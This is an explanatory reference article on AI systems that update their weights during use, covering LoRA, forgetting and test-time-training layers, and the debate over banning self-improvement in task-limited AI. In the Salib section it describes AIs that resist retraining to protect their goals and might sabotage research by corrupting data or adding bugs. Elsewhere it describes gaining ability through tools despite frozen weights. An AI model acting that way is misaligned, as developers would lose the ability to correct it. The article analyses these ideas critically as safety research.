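# Test-time training and continual weight updates in task-limited AI systems

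## What it means for a system to change its weights while in use

Test-time training and continual learning are two ways for an AI system to change its own weights after deployment. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it outputs. In test-time training, a system updates some of its weights on the input or task it is currently handling. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term for updates made during deployment in response to the current query or session, without the usual separate training phase on selected data. In continual learning, a model is updated repeatedly over its working life, and what it learns is meant to last.

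Both methods raise a question about an older proposal in AI safety, task-limited AI, in which a system is meant to carry out bounded orders with bounded effort and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls such a system "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The proposal also forbids the system from improving itself, and it is unclear whether adjusting its weights during a task breaks that rule.

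### Weights and the gradient step

A large language model contains billions of weights, which are decimals such as -0.180 and 0.191. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. Even a specialist would struggle to tell from a list of these weights what the model was trained to do, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's output is, which researchers call the loss, and a rule for changing each weight so that the loss falls. The smallest possible example has one weight, w, and computes its output y by multiplying the input x by that weight: y = wx. Suppose that w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer, the target, is 4. The model outputs 2, so it is off by 2. Taking half the squared error as the loss gives

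loss = ½ (2 − 4)² = 2

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this loss it equals the error times the input, (2 − 4) × 2 = −4, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. A gradient step moves the weight in that direction, by an amount that depends on the gradient and on a multiplier that the developer sets, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

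new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

The prediction moves from 2 to 2.8 and the loss drops from 2 to 0.72. A second step takes w to 1.64 and the prediction to 3.28. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so w approaches 2, where the prediction is exact. With a learning rate of 0.25, the model would have reached the right answer in one step, while at 0.6 it would overshoot by more each time.

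A real network applies the same rule to a large number of weights at once, usually with the loss averaged over many examples. For a language model, the loss typically measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The arithmetic is the same whether a developer runs the step in a data centre before release or a product runs it while a customer waits for an answer.

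Some things that look like learning don't change a system's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name from last week has usually looked it up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database and consults it when needed, much as it would read an attached file. The retrieved text changes the model's answer but not its weights. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

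### Adapters, checkpoints and resets

The direct way to teach a trained model something new is to continue training it on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it produces a second model as large as the original. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that uses fewer computing resources and has since become standard. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

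The saving comes from the way a network arranges its weights. Each layer holds them in rectangular tables, or matrices, and a matrix of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they have 131,072 trainable weights, 0.8 per cent as many as the original matrix. The shared dimension, 16, is the adapter's rank, and it limits how complicated a change the adapter can express. Training begins with B set to zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task usually has a low rank. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. The file saved for each task shrank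 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter with few weights can still have wide effects. The product of B and A is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W can change all 16.8 million entries. The adapter's small size makes it separable from W, because the operator knows exactly which numbers are new and can remove them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. A reset returns a model to the exact weights it had before an update. An operator can reset a model by loading an earlier checkpoint or removing an adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that even after an operator has merged an adapter into the main weights to save computing time, subtracting the adapter's update, BA, recovers the original weights, W. Rounding errors can make the result differ from W, so keeping an untouched copy of W is safer when the match must be exact.

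To reset a system, someone has to know what to undo. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, warns that a fault caused by an update can be mistaken for an ordinary limitation of the model unless the operator has recorded which adapter and checkpoint were active. It therefore recommends keeping a register of adapters as well as a way to roll back versions. A reset also restores only the weights, so any messages the system has sent or notes it has saved to a file remain.

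### Catastrophic forgetting

The one-weight model also shows why repeated updating is risky. Suppose training has brought w to 2, so that the input 2 correctly gives 4. The next example has input 3 and target 3. The model outputs 6, the gradient is (6 − 3) × 3 = 9, and one step at the same learning rate lowers w to 1.1. The old input now gives 2.2 instead of 4, because the new loss contains no term for the earlier example.

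When new training overwrites old knowledge, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. A single weight cannot satisfy two tasks that need different values, but a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well on a given task, and some of those may suit a second task too. Ordinary gradient steps do not search for settings that suit both. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a single network in turn on ten Atari games that a network of this type could play at human level or better. They capped the score for each game at 1, which represented human-level play. With plain gradient descent, the network never learned more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1 out of a possible 10.

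Their remedy was to add a penalty to the loss for the new task:

loss = new-task loss + Σ (λ/2) F (θ − θ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights. For each weight, θ is its current value, θ* is its value after the old task, and F estimates how much the old task depends on it. λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights with a larger F. With this penalty, the network learned to play several of the games.

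A simpler remedy is rehearsal, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught language models sets of facts one after another and tested how much they retained. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3 per cent of what it had learned in the first task, compared with 84.8 per cent when the researchers replayed a sample of the earlier material alongside each new set. Retention came with a trade-off in a longer procedure on a larger model, which combined rehearsal with periodic renewal of the stored file. The model retained the old tasks well, but its recall of each newly taught task fell from 0.761 at the start of the sequence to 0.376 at the end.

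There is some dispute about how serious the problem is in current models. According to *Transformer*, forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. That looks too strong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after the further training that developers now routinely apply, using almost 30 pairings of model and training method. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, because average scores can hide such losses. A model that gains fifty answers and loses fifty others keeps the same average. They also subtracted the effect of lucky guesses, since two models that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25 per cent forgetting.

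On this measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below the level expected from the continual-learning literature, though it was higher in some runs and higher for questions about culture than for most others. But these were large training runs that developers had planned in advance. A system that learns from whatever its users bring gets its data in small batches and in no chosen order. That is closer to the sequences that Liu and colleagues tested, where forgetting without rehearsal was severe.

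### Why most deployed models stay frozen

Most neural networks today go through two phases, which *SoftModel* (2026) describes as training, when the weights change, and service, when they stay constant. Commercial language models generally follow this pattern. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given model name do not change and that any updated version is released under a new name.

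The main reason is testing. Before a release, developers run a long series of evaluations on the finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model acts seriously against its developers' intentions. Such results inform the decision to release, as they did when Anthropic deployed the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But they are evidence about one particular set of weights. If those weights stay fixed, customers use the same model that passed the tests. After an update, the results describe an earlier version, and someone has to find out how far they still hold.

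Liu and colleagues call this, rather than computing time, the main constraint on continual learning in deployment. A released model accumulates benchmark results, adversarial reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. Their method keeps that file recoverable. Many released models store each weight in rounded form, as one of sixteen codes plus a shared scale. The method keeps each updated weight close enough to its stored value that it still rounds to the same code, so rounding the updated weights again restores the original file. They checked this on as many as 24 billion weights and report two runs in which a single weight moved outside its permitted range. They do not claim that the original's test results apply to the updated model, which is meant to behave differently, but the original remains available as a fixed baseline to compare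 it with and return to.

The same caution applies to updates that clearly work. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) discusses systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions, and it warns that a system's success in adapting to new conditions is not evidence that it is still safe. An update improves what its loss measures, but other properties can get better or worse, and detecting those changes requires a separate test.

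Manipulation is another worry. According to Transformer, if a chatbot updated itself on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily train it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. One set of weights often serves many people, so a change caused by one user could affect all the others.

Anthropic notes that even when a model's weights are frozen and its name stays the same, the software around it, including its safety filters and the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities, can change and produce small differences in behaviour. A frozen model also cannot learn from its own mistakes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, describes existing models as unable to effectively transfer what they pick up from the text in front of them into long-term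 memory. Much current research aims to let models update their weights during use, and at least one commercial product already does so every few hours, based on its users' activity.

### Five questions to ask of any update

"Updating its own weights" describes systems that may have little in common beyond the gradient step. Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by what the system improves and who validates the result, and they separately note how long different kinds of change persist. Five similar questions allow a comparison between systems, with an ordinary model released with frozen weights as the baseline.

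1. Who starts the update? In an ordinary release, the developer decides to train a new version. Elsewhere a timer may trigger the update, or the arrival of an input, or the system's own output.

2. What signal drives it? Every gradient step lowers some measured error, and the measurement has to come from somewhere: the next word of a text, a program that passes its tests, a user's reaction, the model's opinion of its own work. Chen and colleagues rank such signals from formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, down to a model's unaided self-assessment, and find that the improvements researchers have demonstrated are stronger where the signal is.

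3. Which weights change? Training a new release may change all of them. Other systems train only an adapter, or only a small set of "fast weights" that change while the model reads one input.

4. How long does the change last? A released version keeps its weights until the developer retires it. An update in use may disappear at the end of an input or a task, or it may become the starting point for the next update, in which case errors can accumulate.

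5. What checks it? A new release has to get through its developer's evaluations. Other updates may face an acceptance test, a check that an updated model must pass before it replaces the one in use, with people reviewing each change or only auditing the results. Some systems apply their updates with no human review. Where the weights change many times within a single input, nobody can run a full evaluation between one step and the next, so any human check has to fall on the learning rule beforehand or on the output afterwards.

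## The proposal to build AI that does not improve itself

The case for task-limited AI comes mostly from a group of reference articles on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yudkowsky edited one of them and shaped the views behind the others. The articles are about a decade old and predate today's systems that update their weights while in use. The ban on self-improvement takes a different form in each article.

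### Bounded orders and limited power

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines task-directed AGI as a system that carries out bounded orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. He calls the alternative, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, a sovereign.

A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its designers also have less to specify. Explaining to an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. And a genie needs only as much power as its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The article suggests only that the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that people in charge of an obedient and powerful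 machine face a continuing temptation to misuse it.

This definition does not rule out self-improvement. Arbital claims only that people could in principle limit a task-directed system to the power its tasks need, if they solve the safety problems involved.

A bounded order doesn't by itself limit the effort a system puts into it. Suppose the order is to paint one car pink, and the system scores 1 if the car is pink and 0 if it isn't. A system that maximises its expected score, which here equals the probability that the car is pink, always has a reason to do more. At 99 per cent confidence its expected score is 0.99. Another inspection might raise that to 0.999, and a better camera might raise it further. Salib (2024), a law professor, gives a similar example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, in which an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room could consume a large share of the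 world's resources rechecking its work. Self-improvement is another way to raise the odds, so a small order can lead to it. The definition therefore also needs to require that the system's preference for the outcome stops rising as it puts in more effort.

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky gives the general rule as "don't run the search", in contrast to "make sure the search returns the correct answer". A system designed by this rule never starts looking for more power. The alternative would let a system look for any way of doing its task, including ways of gaining power, and rely on a safeguard to reject the bad ones.

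He sees two obstacles. Extra power is useful for so many purposes that the search for it could begin in many parts of a system, and designers would have to prevent it in all of them. It is also hard to limit one ability at a time, because a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that designers could weaken independently. This second obstacle applies directly to weight updates, since a developer who trains a model to reason better about cars cannot assume that its reasoning about planes will stay the same.

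### Known algorithms and the calculator

The explicit ban on self-improvement appears in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*. The article describes a powerful AI that people have built from algorithms they understand, and that doesn't extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come simply from running on a very large cluster of computers, while its builders continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. *Task-directed AGI* lists this design as one kind of genie and states the condition a little more loosely. It describes such systems as "not self-modifying or very weakly self-modifying", so their algorithms and representations are mostly known and mostly stable. A representation is the internal pattern a system uses to encode something it reasons about, such as a person or a car.

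Stability preserves the work that people have already done on a system. If a system reorganises itself after engineers have found the pattern that stands for a person, they may have to find it again. According to Arbital, a known-algorithm design should make this problem much simpler, along with the problems of limiting dangerous capabilities and ensuring reflective stability. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the last of these as the problem of building an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably pursue the same goal afterwards. Designers who forbid self-modification can set most of that problem aside.

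Known-algorithm AIs give up whatever capability self-improvement would have added. Nobody knows how much that is or at what stage of development it would arrive, so it is unclear whether such an AI could reach a decisive level of capability before less cautious rivals did. According to Arbital, this is one of several reasons the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, did not restrict its attention to these designs.

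The article also warns that intending to build such a system isn't enough to get one. People cannot modify their own brains, but they were dissatisfied with how their brains did arithmetic, so they built calculators from materials around them. An AI that cannot alter its own algorithms, but would prefer to think differently, might do something similar. Constant supervision might catch most attempts but miss a few. The article therefore recommends continuing to study reflective stability even for an AI not meant to modify itself, so that the way it thinks is not too far from the way it would choose to think.

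The comparison assumes an AI with preferences about its own reasoning, which not every system has, but the loophole doesn't depend on those preferences. A model with frozen weights that can write and run programs may save a useful one and reuse it later, just because it helps with the job. The model could then do more than before, even though its weights would be identical to the ones its developer tested. Anyone who wants to prevent self-improvement therefore has to decide how to treat tools and stored files as well as weights.

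### The dispute over what counts as self-modification

A critic in the comments on Arbital's article sees no meaningful distinction between an AI modifying itself and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already develop AI with powerful software. That software will improve, and at some point human involvement will no longer speed up the work. Each improvement may leave people understanding the resulting systems better or worse, depending on the kind of tool, but whether the tool is working on itself makes no obvious difference.

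The critic then infers that Yudkowsky must be worried that AI systems will become extremely good at designing capable AI before they are much use for keeping it under control. The critic argues that this problem would exist even if no system ever modified its own code. Refusing the help of such systems means developing AI more slowly than others could, which works only if the world coordinates well. The critic expects coordination to fail unless people become convinced that the situation is dire. If an AI starts designing successors without permission, its makers have already lost control of it. The critic allows one exception, which is that self-modification might turn a local failure into a catastrophe if AI can advance extremely fast.

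A reply defends the article. It refers to Yudkowsky in the third person, so it is not safe to quote it as his own statement. The defender accepts the reconstruction as the right kind of worry and thinks the unevenness very likely. One precedent is Eurisko, an early AI program that achieved some self-improvement while leaving every problem of control to its programmer, Douglas Lenat. The defender then draws the line that the critic could not find:

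- A neural network undergoing gradient descent, the repeated gradient steps of ordinary training, can count as "improving itself" if someone wants to define it that way.
- Compared with current systems, however, this does not change the algorithm so far that people no longer understand what is going on.
- The ban is aimed at the kinds of AI-made improvement that would make important parts of a system very hard to understand. A well-resourced organisation with a lead over its rivals might be able to do without them.

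The critic concedes that researchers can measure whether a new AI design performs better but may be able to judge its alignment only by asking a person, which could become a bottleneck. The critic also concedes that keeping the same designs for longer can make control easier. But the critic rejects the claim that AI systems will be no help at all with alignment, and with it the idea that the ban is fundamentally different from other ways of trading performance for a little safety.

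Both sides have a point, but the defender's line is less clear than it looks, because "the algorithm" can mean either the learning rule or whatever the trained network computes. People fully understand the rule for gradient descent, which the last section worked through for a single weight, but what the network computes is hard to read from its weights. The defender permits gradient descent because people know the rule. The benefits claimed for the design, however, depend on knowing the AI's representations, which the defender hopes will be "reasonably transparent and known" so that people can monitor its thoughts. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. People may not understand a frozen network's representations even though they are stable, and if the network keeps learning, they may not be stable either.

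A third comment addresses this gap by describing an agent that is good at finding new features and training itself on them. A feature is a property of the data that a system uses in its reasoning, as a spam filter might use the number of links in a message. The agent's designers supply a first set of features, and over time the agent replaces it with a much better one. The commenter thinks something like this might even reach general intelligence, notes that it isn't self-modification in the classic sense, and asks where it belongs. No one in the thread answers. Neural networks already learn their own features in ordinary training, but the commenter's agent continues the process and directs it.

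If modifying oneself and designing a successor are the same activity, as the critic holds, then a ban on the first that permits the second achieves nothing. That supports widening the ban at least as much as dropping it. The critic also treats every loss of control as equal by saying that people have already lost once an AI acts without permission. A misbehaving system whose abilities stay fixed may be easier to contain than one that is gaining new ones.

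### Improvement as the developer's job

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposes an arrangement that might avoid sacrificing capability. AI research consists of tasks that AI systems can increasingly perform. As they do, better systems can help build still better ones, so the technology as a whole can improve recursively without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler contrasts this distributed process with the older picture of self-improvement inside one opaque agent. In his model, AI systems provide services, including the development of new services, and agents are among the products of this process but do not drive it.

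The proposal separates learning from competence. A system can be excellent at translating without being the system that learns to translate better. Drexler gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which can pool their experience. The manufacturer can gather recordings from the whole fleet, train a new version and test it before any car receives it, so no individual car has to change its own software after a near miss. Drexler also argues that strongly self-modifying agents lose their usefulness even as they become easier to build, because by then other systems will provide the same capabilities.

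He agrees with the critic that the mechanisms people call self-improvement have no special connection to agents. But he concludes from this that if improvement happens in a development process, people can guide and monitor it there, and the system that carries out tasks can remain as its developer shipped it.

Moving improvement out of the AI system and into the development process moves the danger there too. Drexler expects that process to become very fast, and he argues that people can oversee it from outside the central research loop without slowing it down. If the systems in that loop are much better at raising capability than at checking safety, the overseers face the same imbalance that worried the defender of the known-algorithm design. Drexler accepts that these services could make dangerous agents easier to build. His proposal also relies on some separation between development and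 use, and little of it remains when a developer gathers data from a product's users and retrains the product every few hours.

### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Salib questions whether a ban on self-improvement would prevent much. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that a very capable AI threatens people. This is his reply to the standard argument that a capable AI will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He notes that words such as "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here, because the argument requires only that the system acts as if it had goals.

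He develops it with the example of an AI that makes paper clips. This AI builds a more capable second one and gives it a copy of its own objective, which gives an AI credit only for the clips it makes itself. The second AI therefore competes with the first for steel. The first AI could avoid this by linking both systems to a single shared score, or by retraining itself so that it becomes the second AI. Neither solves the problem, because training does not reliably produce an AI that cares about its official objective. The first AI may have been rewarded so often for bending metal that it now pursues bending itself. The second may discover that casting clips in a mould is faster, and come to pursue casting. It would then fail by the first AI's standards, despite its better official score, because it no longer pursues bending.

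Salib's argument explicitly includes weight updates. He argues that an AI that let further training change its parameters could end up with goals that conflict with its present ones. In a forum comment, he adds that the changed AI would not want to change back, because it would now be protecting its new goals. He thinks an AI might avoid this if it could interpret its own parameters well enough to notice the drift and stop in time.

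Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can follow the argument for the risk, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would wait until it could improve itself safely, and progress would level off near human ability if the choice were left to AI systems. The most dangerous orders are those in which alignment comes before recognition of the risk, because such an AI would never have a reason to wait. Salib thinks these orders are unlikely, because if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it too. He also thinks that a few AIs with a reason to wait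 could coordinate to do so, for instance by showing each other their code.

The logic is careful, but the evidence for the ordering is thin. Salib relies partly on GPT-4, a 2023 language model that could explain the risk but was not yet very good at AI research. A model that can explain a danger may still take part in the dangerous activity when someone asks it to. The argument also covers only systems that have some model of their own goals. Salib sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, while calling them a serious danger in their own right. Designers build in many of the updates described in the following sections, and the model has no choice about them, so any reluctance it had would make no difference.

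Even where the argument applies, it is less reassuring than it seems. Salib grants that an AI could run itself on faster hardware at relatively low risk to its goals, so an AI that avoided retraining would still have reason to gain power in ways that don't change its weights, as people did with calculators. An AI that protects its goals from its own changes also has the same reason to protect them from its developers. Salib suggests that such systems might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, and counts this as a possible benefit because it could prevent people from building something worse. The same behaviour would be a serious failure for a developer who needs to correct a faulty model by retraining it.

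### Four readings of the ban

The ban in these texts protects several things, and an update may threaten one without affecting the others. None of the texts separates them, so the four readings below are this reference's own. Each takes a different concern in the texts as the purpose of the ban.

The fixed-weights reading, the strictest, takes "not self-modifying" literally and allows no weight changes during use. This guards against people relying on a system that is no longer the one they examined. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a paper on agents that rewrite themselves, warns against letting each modification add its own independent chance of catastrophic failure. A system with fixed weights adds no such chance through weight changes. But this reading could fail, as the calculator shows, because a system may gain abilities through programs, notes or other models while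 its weights stay the same.

The reply about gradient descent suggests a looser version, the fixed-algorithm reading, under which weights may change, but only by a learning rule that people designed and understand. This guards against an AI that redesigns how it learns until nobody can follow it and existing monitoring methods stop working. It could fail because a rule that people understand can still produce results they don't expect. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for the chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. Ordinary training had taught it to value the keys themselves.

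On the capability-ceiling reading, the method of updating doesn't matter as long as the system gains no power beyond what its task needs. This reading follows *Task-directed AGI* and *Limited AGI* most closely. Surplus power is dangerous because it makes any error in the system's goals more harmful and could help the system gain still more power. The weakness of this reading, as Yudkowsky's point about cars and planes suggests, is that abilities share machinery. Training on one task can therefore strengthen others, and a developer who tests only the intended task won't see those gains.

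The outside-decision reading permits weight changes if people, not the system, decide whether and when they happen and on what data. It draws on Drexler's separate development process and on the builders who monitor the known-algorithm agent. It guards against a system that steers its own development or creates successors nobody asked for. It could fail if people still formally approve updates but can no longer judge them, for example because updates arrive faster than anyone can study them.

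The agent in the third comment, which finds and trains itself on new features, breaks the fixed-weights reading if it keeps learning during use. It satisfies the fixed-algorithm reading as long as it uses a training rule that people wrote and understand. Whether it stays under the capability ceiling depends on how good its new features are, and an agent that reached general intelligence this way would almost certainly have exceeded the needs of any ordinary task. It breaks the outside-decision reading if it also chooses for itself what to train on. An agent that retrained its own model without being asked would break that reading too, even if it used conventional gradient steps.

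## Layers that update their weights while reading one input

The shortest-lived weight updates happen inside a model while it reads a single text. Some layers have a small set of fast weights, W, which they update with every word or block of words and reset for the next text. The idea dates from the 1980s, but researchers have returned to it because long texts take a lot of compute to process.

Most language models are Transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token reaches a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three more vectors from it: a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label for the information in the value, and the query is used to find relevant information from earlier tokens. The layer compares the query with every earlier key and mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. It has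 to keep all those keys and values, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Fast weights replace the growing list with a matrix of fixed size.

### One gradient step per token

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer of this kind and named it a test-time training layer. In its simplest form it does four things for each token:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three matrices to get the key k, the value v and the query q. The developer's training sets these matrices, and they stay fixed during use.
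2. It applies W to the key and measures how far the result is from the value: loss = ½‖Wk − v‖², half the sum of the squared errors.
3. It takes one gradient step on this loss, changing only W.
4. It applies the new W to the query, and Wq is the layer's output.

This is a larger version of the one-weight model from the first section, with the key as input and the value as target. The gradient is again the error times the input, (Wk − v)kᵀ. The raised T makes the product a matrix, with one entry for each pairing of a number in the error with a number in the key. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the key and the value both come from the token.

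The network learns in two loops. In the outer loop, before release, the developer trains the whole network to predict text well with W changing as it reads. In the inner loop, during use, only W changes. People write the form of the inner rule, but the outer loop determines much of its content, including what the keys and values represent. In the fuller version that Sun and colleagues tested, the outer loop also learns how large a step the inner rule takes for each token.

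### How the gradient step becomes attention

Suppose that W starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the layer computes every gradient at that starting point. Then Wk is zero, the gradient for each token is −vkᵀ, and subtracting the gradients gives

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

Applying this W to the current query gives

Wqₜ = v₁(k₁·qₜ) + v₂(k₂·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which measures how well a key matches the query. The output is therefore a mix of all the values so far, each weighted by its match, as in attention. Ordinary attention also rescales these weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. Without this rescaling, the result is unnormalised linear attention, an existing design that needs less compute. Sun and colleagues proved the equivalence using a loss without the ½ and a learning rate of ½, which produces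 the same update.

If the layer takes its steps one after another, each gradient depends on the W that the previous token left behind:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Under the delta rule, a layer looks up what its weight matrix W already returns for the new key and adds only the difference between the new value and that result. Layers that work this way are called DeltaNet layers.

A two-token example shows how the two versions differ. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 4, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 3. Each value is a single number, so W is a row of two numbers.

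Linear attention multiplies each value by its key and adds the results, so W = 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.8, 2.4). A query equal to the first key returns 5.8 instead of 4, and one equal to the second returns 5.4 instead of 3. The keys aren't orthogonal, so each result includes part of the other token's value.

Under the delta rule, W is (4, 0) after the first token. For the second key it returns 2.4, which is 0.6 short of the target, so the step adds 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and W becomes (4.36, 0.48). The second key now returns 3, but the first returns 4.36 instead of 4. Learning the second token has slightly damaged the memory of the first, which is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale.

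Updating W along the way also helps in practice. In a model with 125 million weights, Sun and colleagues refreshed W every 16 tokens instead of computing every gradient at the starting W. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change they made.

### What counts as a weight

Layers like these already run in large models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also fade the old contents of W, has been tested at large scale in Moonshot AI's model Kimi Linear. Some of Kimi Linear's layers do what amounts to a gradient step for every token they read, even though an operator who loads the model file and never edits it would normally call the model frozen.

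The fixed-weights reading of the ban on self-improvement allows this only if W does not count as a weight. Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", because the outer loop does not train it directly. But W helps determine the network's output, as any weight does. The mathematics can't settle the question, because Sun and colleagues prove that ordinary attention is also a test-time training layer, one whose "learner" stores every example and averages the relevant ones. Every Transformer would therefore break the ban if fitting the mathematical description of learning were enough to break it.

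A more useful test is whether W returns to the same starting point for each new input. If it does, the released file and the input determine what the model computes, as they do for an ordinary frozen model. The fast weights also change during evaluation, so the results cover the updates. Those results do not cover every state that W could reach after a very long or unusual text, but the same is true of the stored keys and values in ordinary attention.

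There is also some doubt about whether these layers learn in any useful sense. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) extended the link with linear attention to fast weights with several layers, as long as the last is a plain matrix. They then retrained a language model from scratch with the inner step reversed, so that every update increased the error between Wk and v. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. When they let trained models take extra inner steps on each input, the inner error fell, but the models did worse at their tasks.

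The reversal works because the rest of the network can adapt to it. In the linear-attention example, reversed steps would return −5.8 where the normal ones return 5.8, and a network that had learned to flip the sign of its values would get 5.8 back. W still carries information from earlier tokens, but the experiments undermine the idea that the layer works by getting better at predicting values from keys. That idea had led researchers to build more elaborate optimisers and deeper fast weights. The finding complicates the fixed-algorithm reading, which permits only learning rules that people understand. Researchers wrote the whole rule themselves, but if Liu and colleagues are right, many of them misunderstood why it worked.

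### Training on the text itself

That criticism applies to layers that match keys to values. Tandon and colleagues dropped the matching and had the model continue its original training on the text it is reading. Their model, TTT-E2E, predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the token that comes next, and takes a gradient step about every 1,000 tokens. Its attention layers cover only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in its updated weights.

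The updates change the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately and store much of its general knowledge. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release. In a small trial, training an ordinary model on its input this way helped only slightly. The gains came when the outer loop prepared the starting weights. It ran the updates on each training text, then adjusted the starting weights to reduce the resulting error. This requires gradients of gradients, and it made training 3.4 times slower than for a standard Transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

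At 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a Transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest inputs 2.7 times faster. It was far worse at recalling exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the full-attention model found it 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6 per cent of the time. They expected this, because compression discards details that seem irrelevant. A system that carries out bounded orders may lose the bounds in the same way. For example, a spending limit stated once at the start of a long job could fade from the weights while the general sense of the job remained.

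TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. Each time it has written a block of 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on that block before continuing. The developers' rule still determines when and how the step happens, but the model produces the data. There is little evidence that this is harmless. Tandon and colleagues had their models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens, scored the results with another language model, and read about 20 samples, which they found reasonable. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and they had no task to carry out.

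### Updating a released model's own weights

TTT-E2E needs a model trained for it from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, looked for a way to add fast weights to models that already exist. The team, from ByteDance and Peking University, used the last matrix of the MLP in selected blocks, W_down. For each token, the numbers entering this matrix, z, serve as the key. The target, v, is a learned combination of nearby tokens that includes the ones coming next. After each chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens, the model adds the products of targets and keys to the matrix:

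new W_down = W_down + η(v₁z₁ᵀ + v₂z₂ᵀ + …)

Here η is the learning rate. The next chunk passes through the new matrix, and the model restores the original matrix at the end of a document.

Unlike Sun and colleagues' W, which exists only as a working memory, W_down holds knowledge from the model's original training. Anyone comparing the model in memory with its released file halfway through a document would find that they differed. But the update only adds, so the output for a later token splits into two parts:

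W_down z + η[v₁(z₁·z) + v₂(z₂·z) + …]

The first part is what the frozen model would compute from z, and the second is linear attention over the earlier chunks. An engineer could leave W_down unchanged, store the sum in a separate matrix and get the same outputs, apart from rounding. A rule against changing the released weights would then forbid one program and allow another that produces the same outputs up to rounding.

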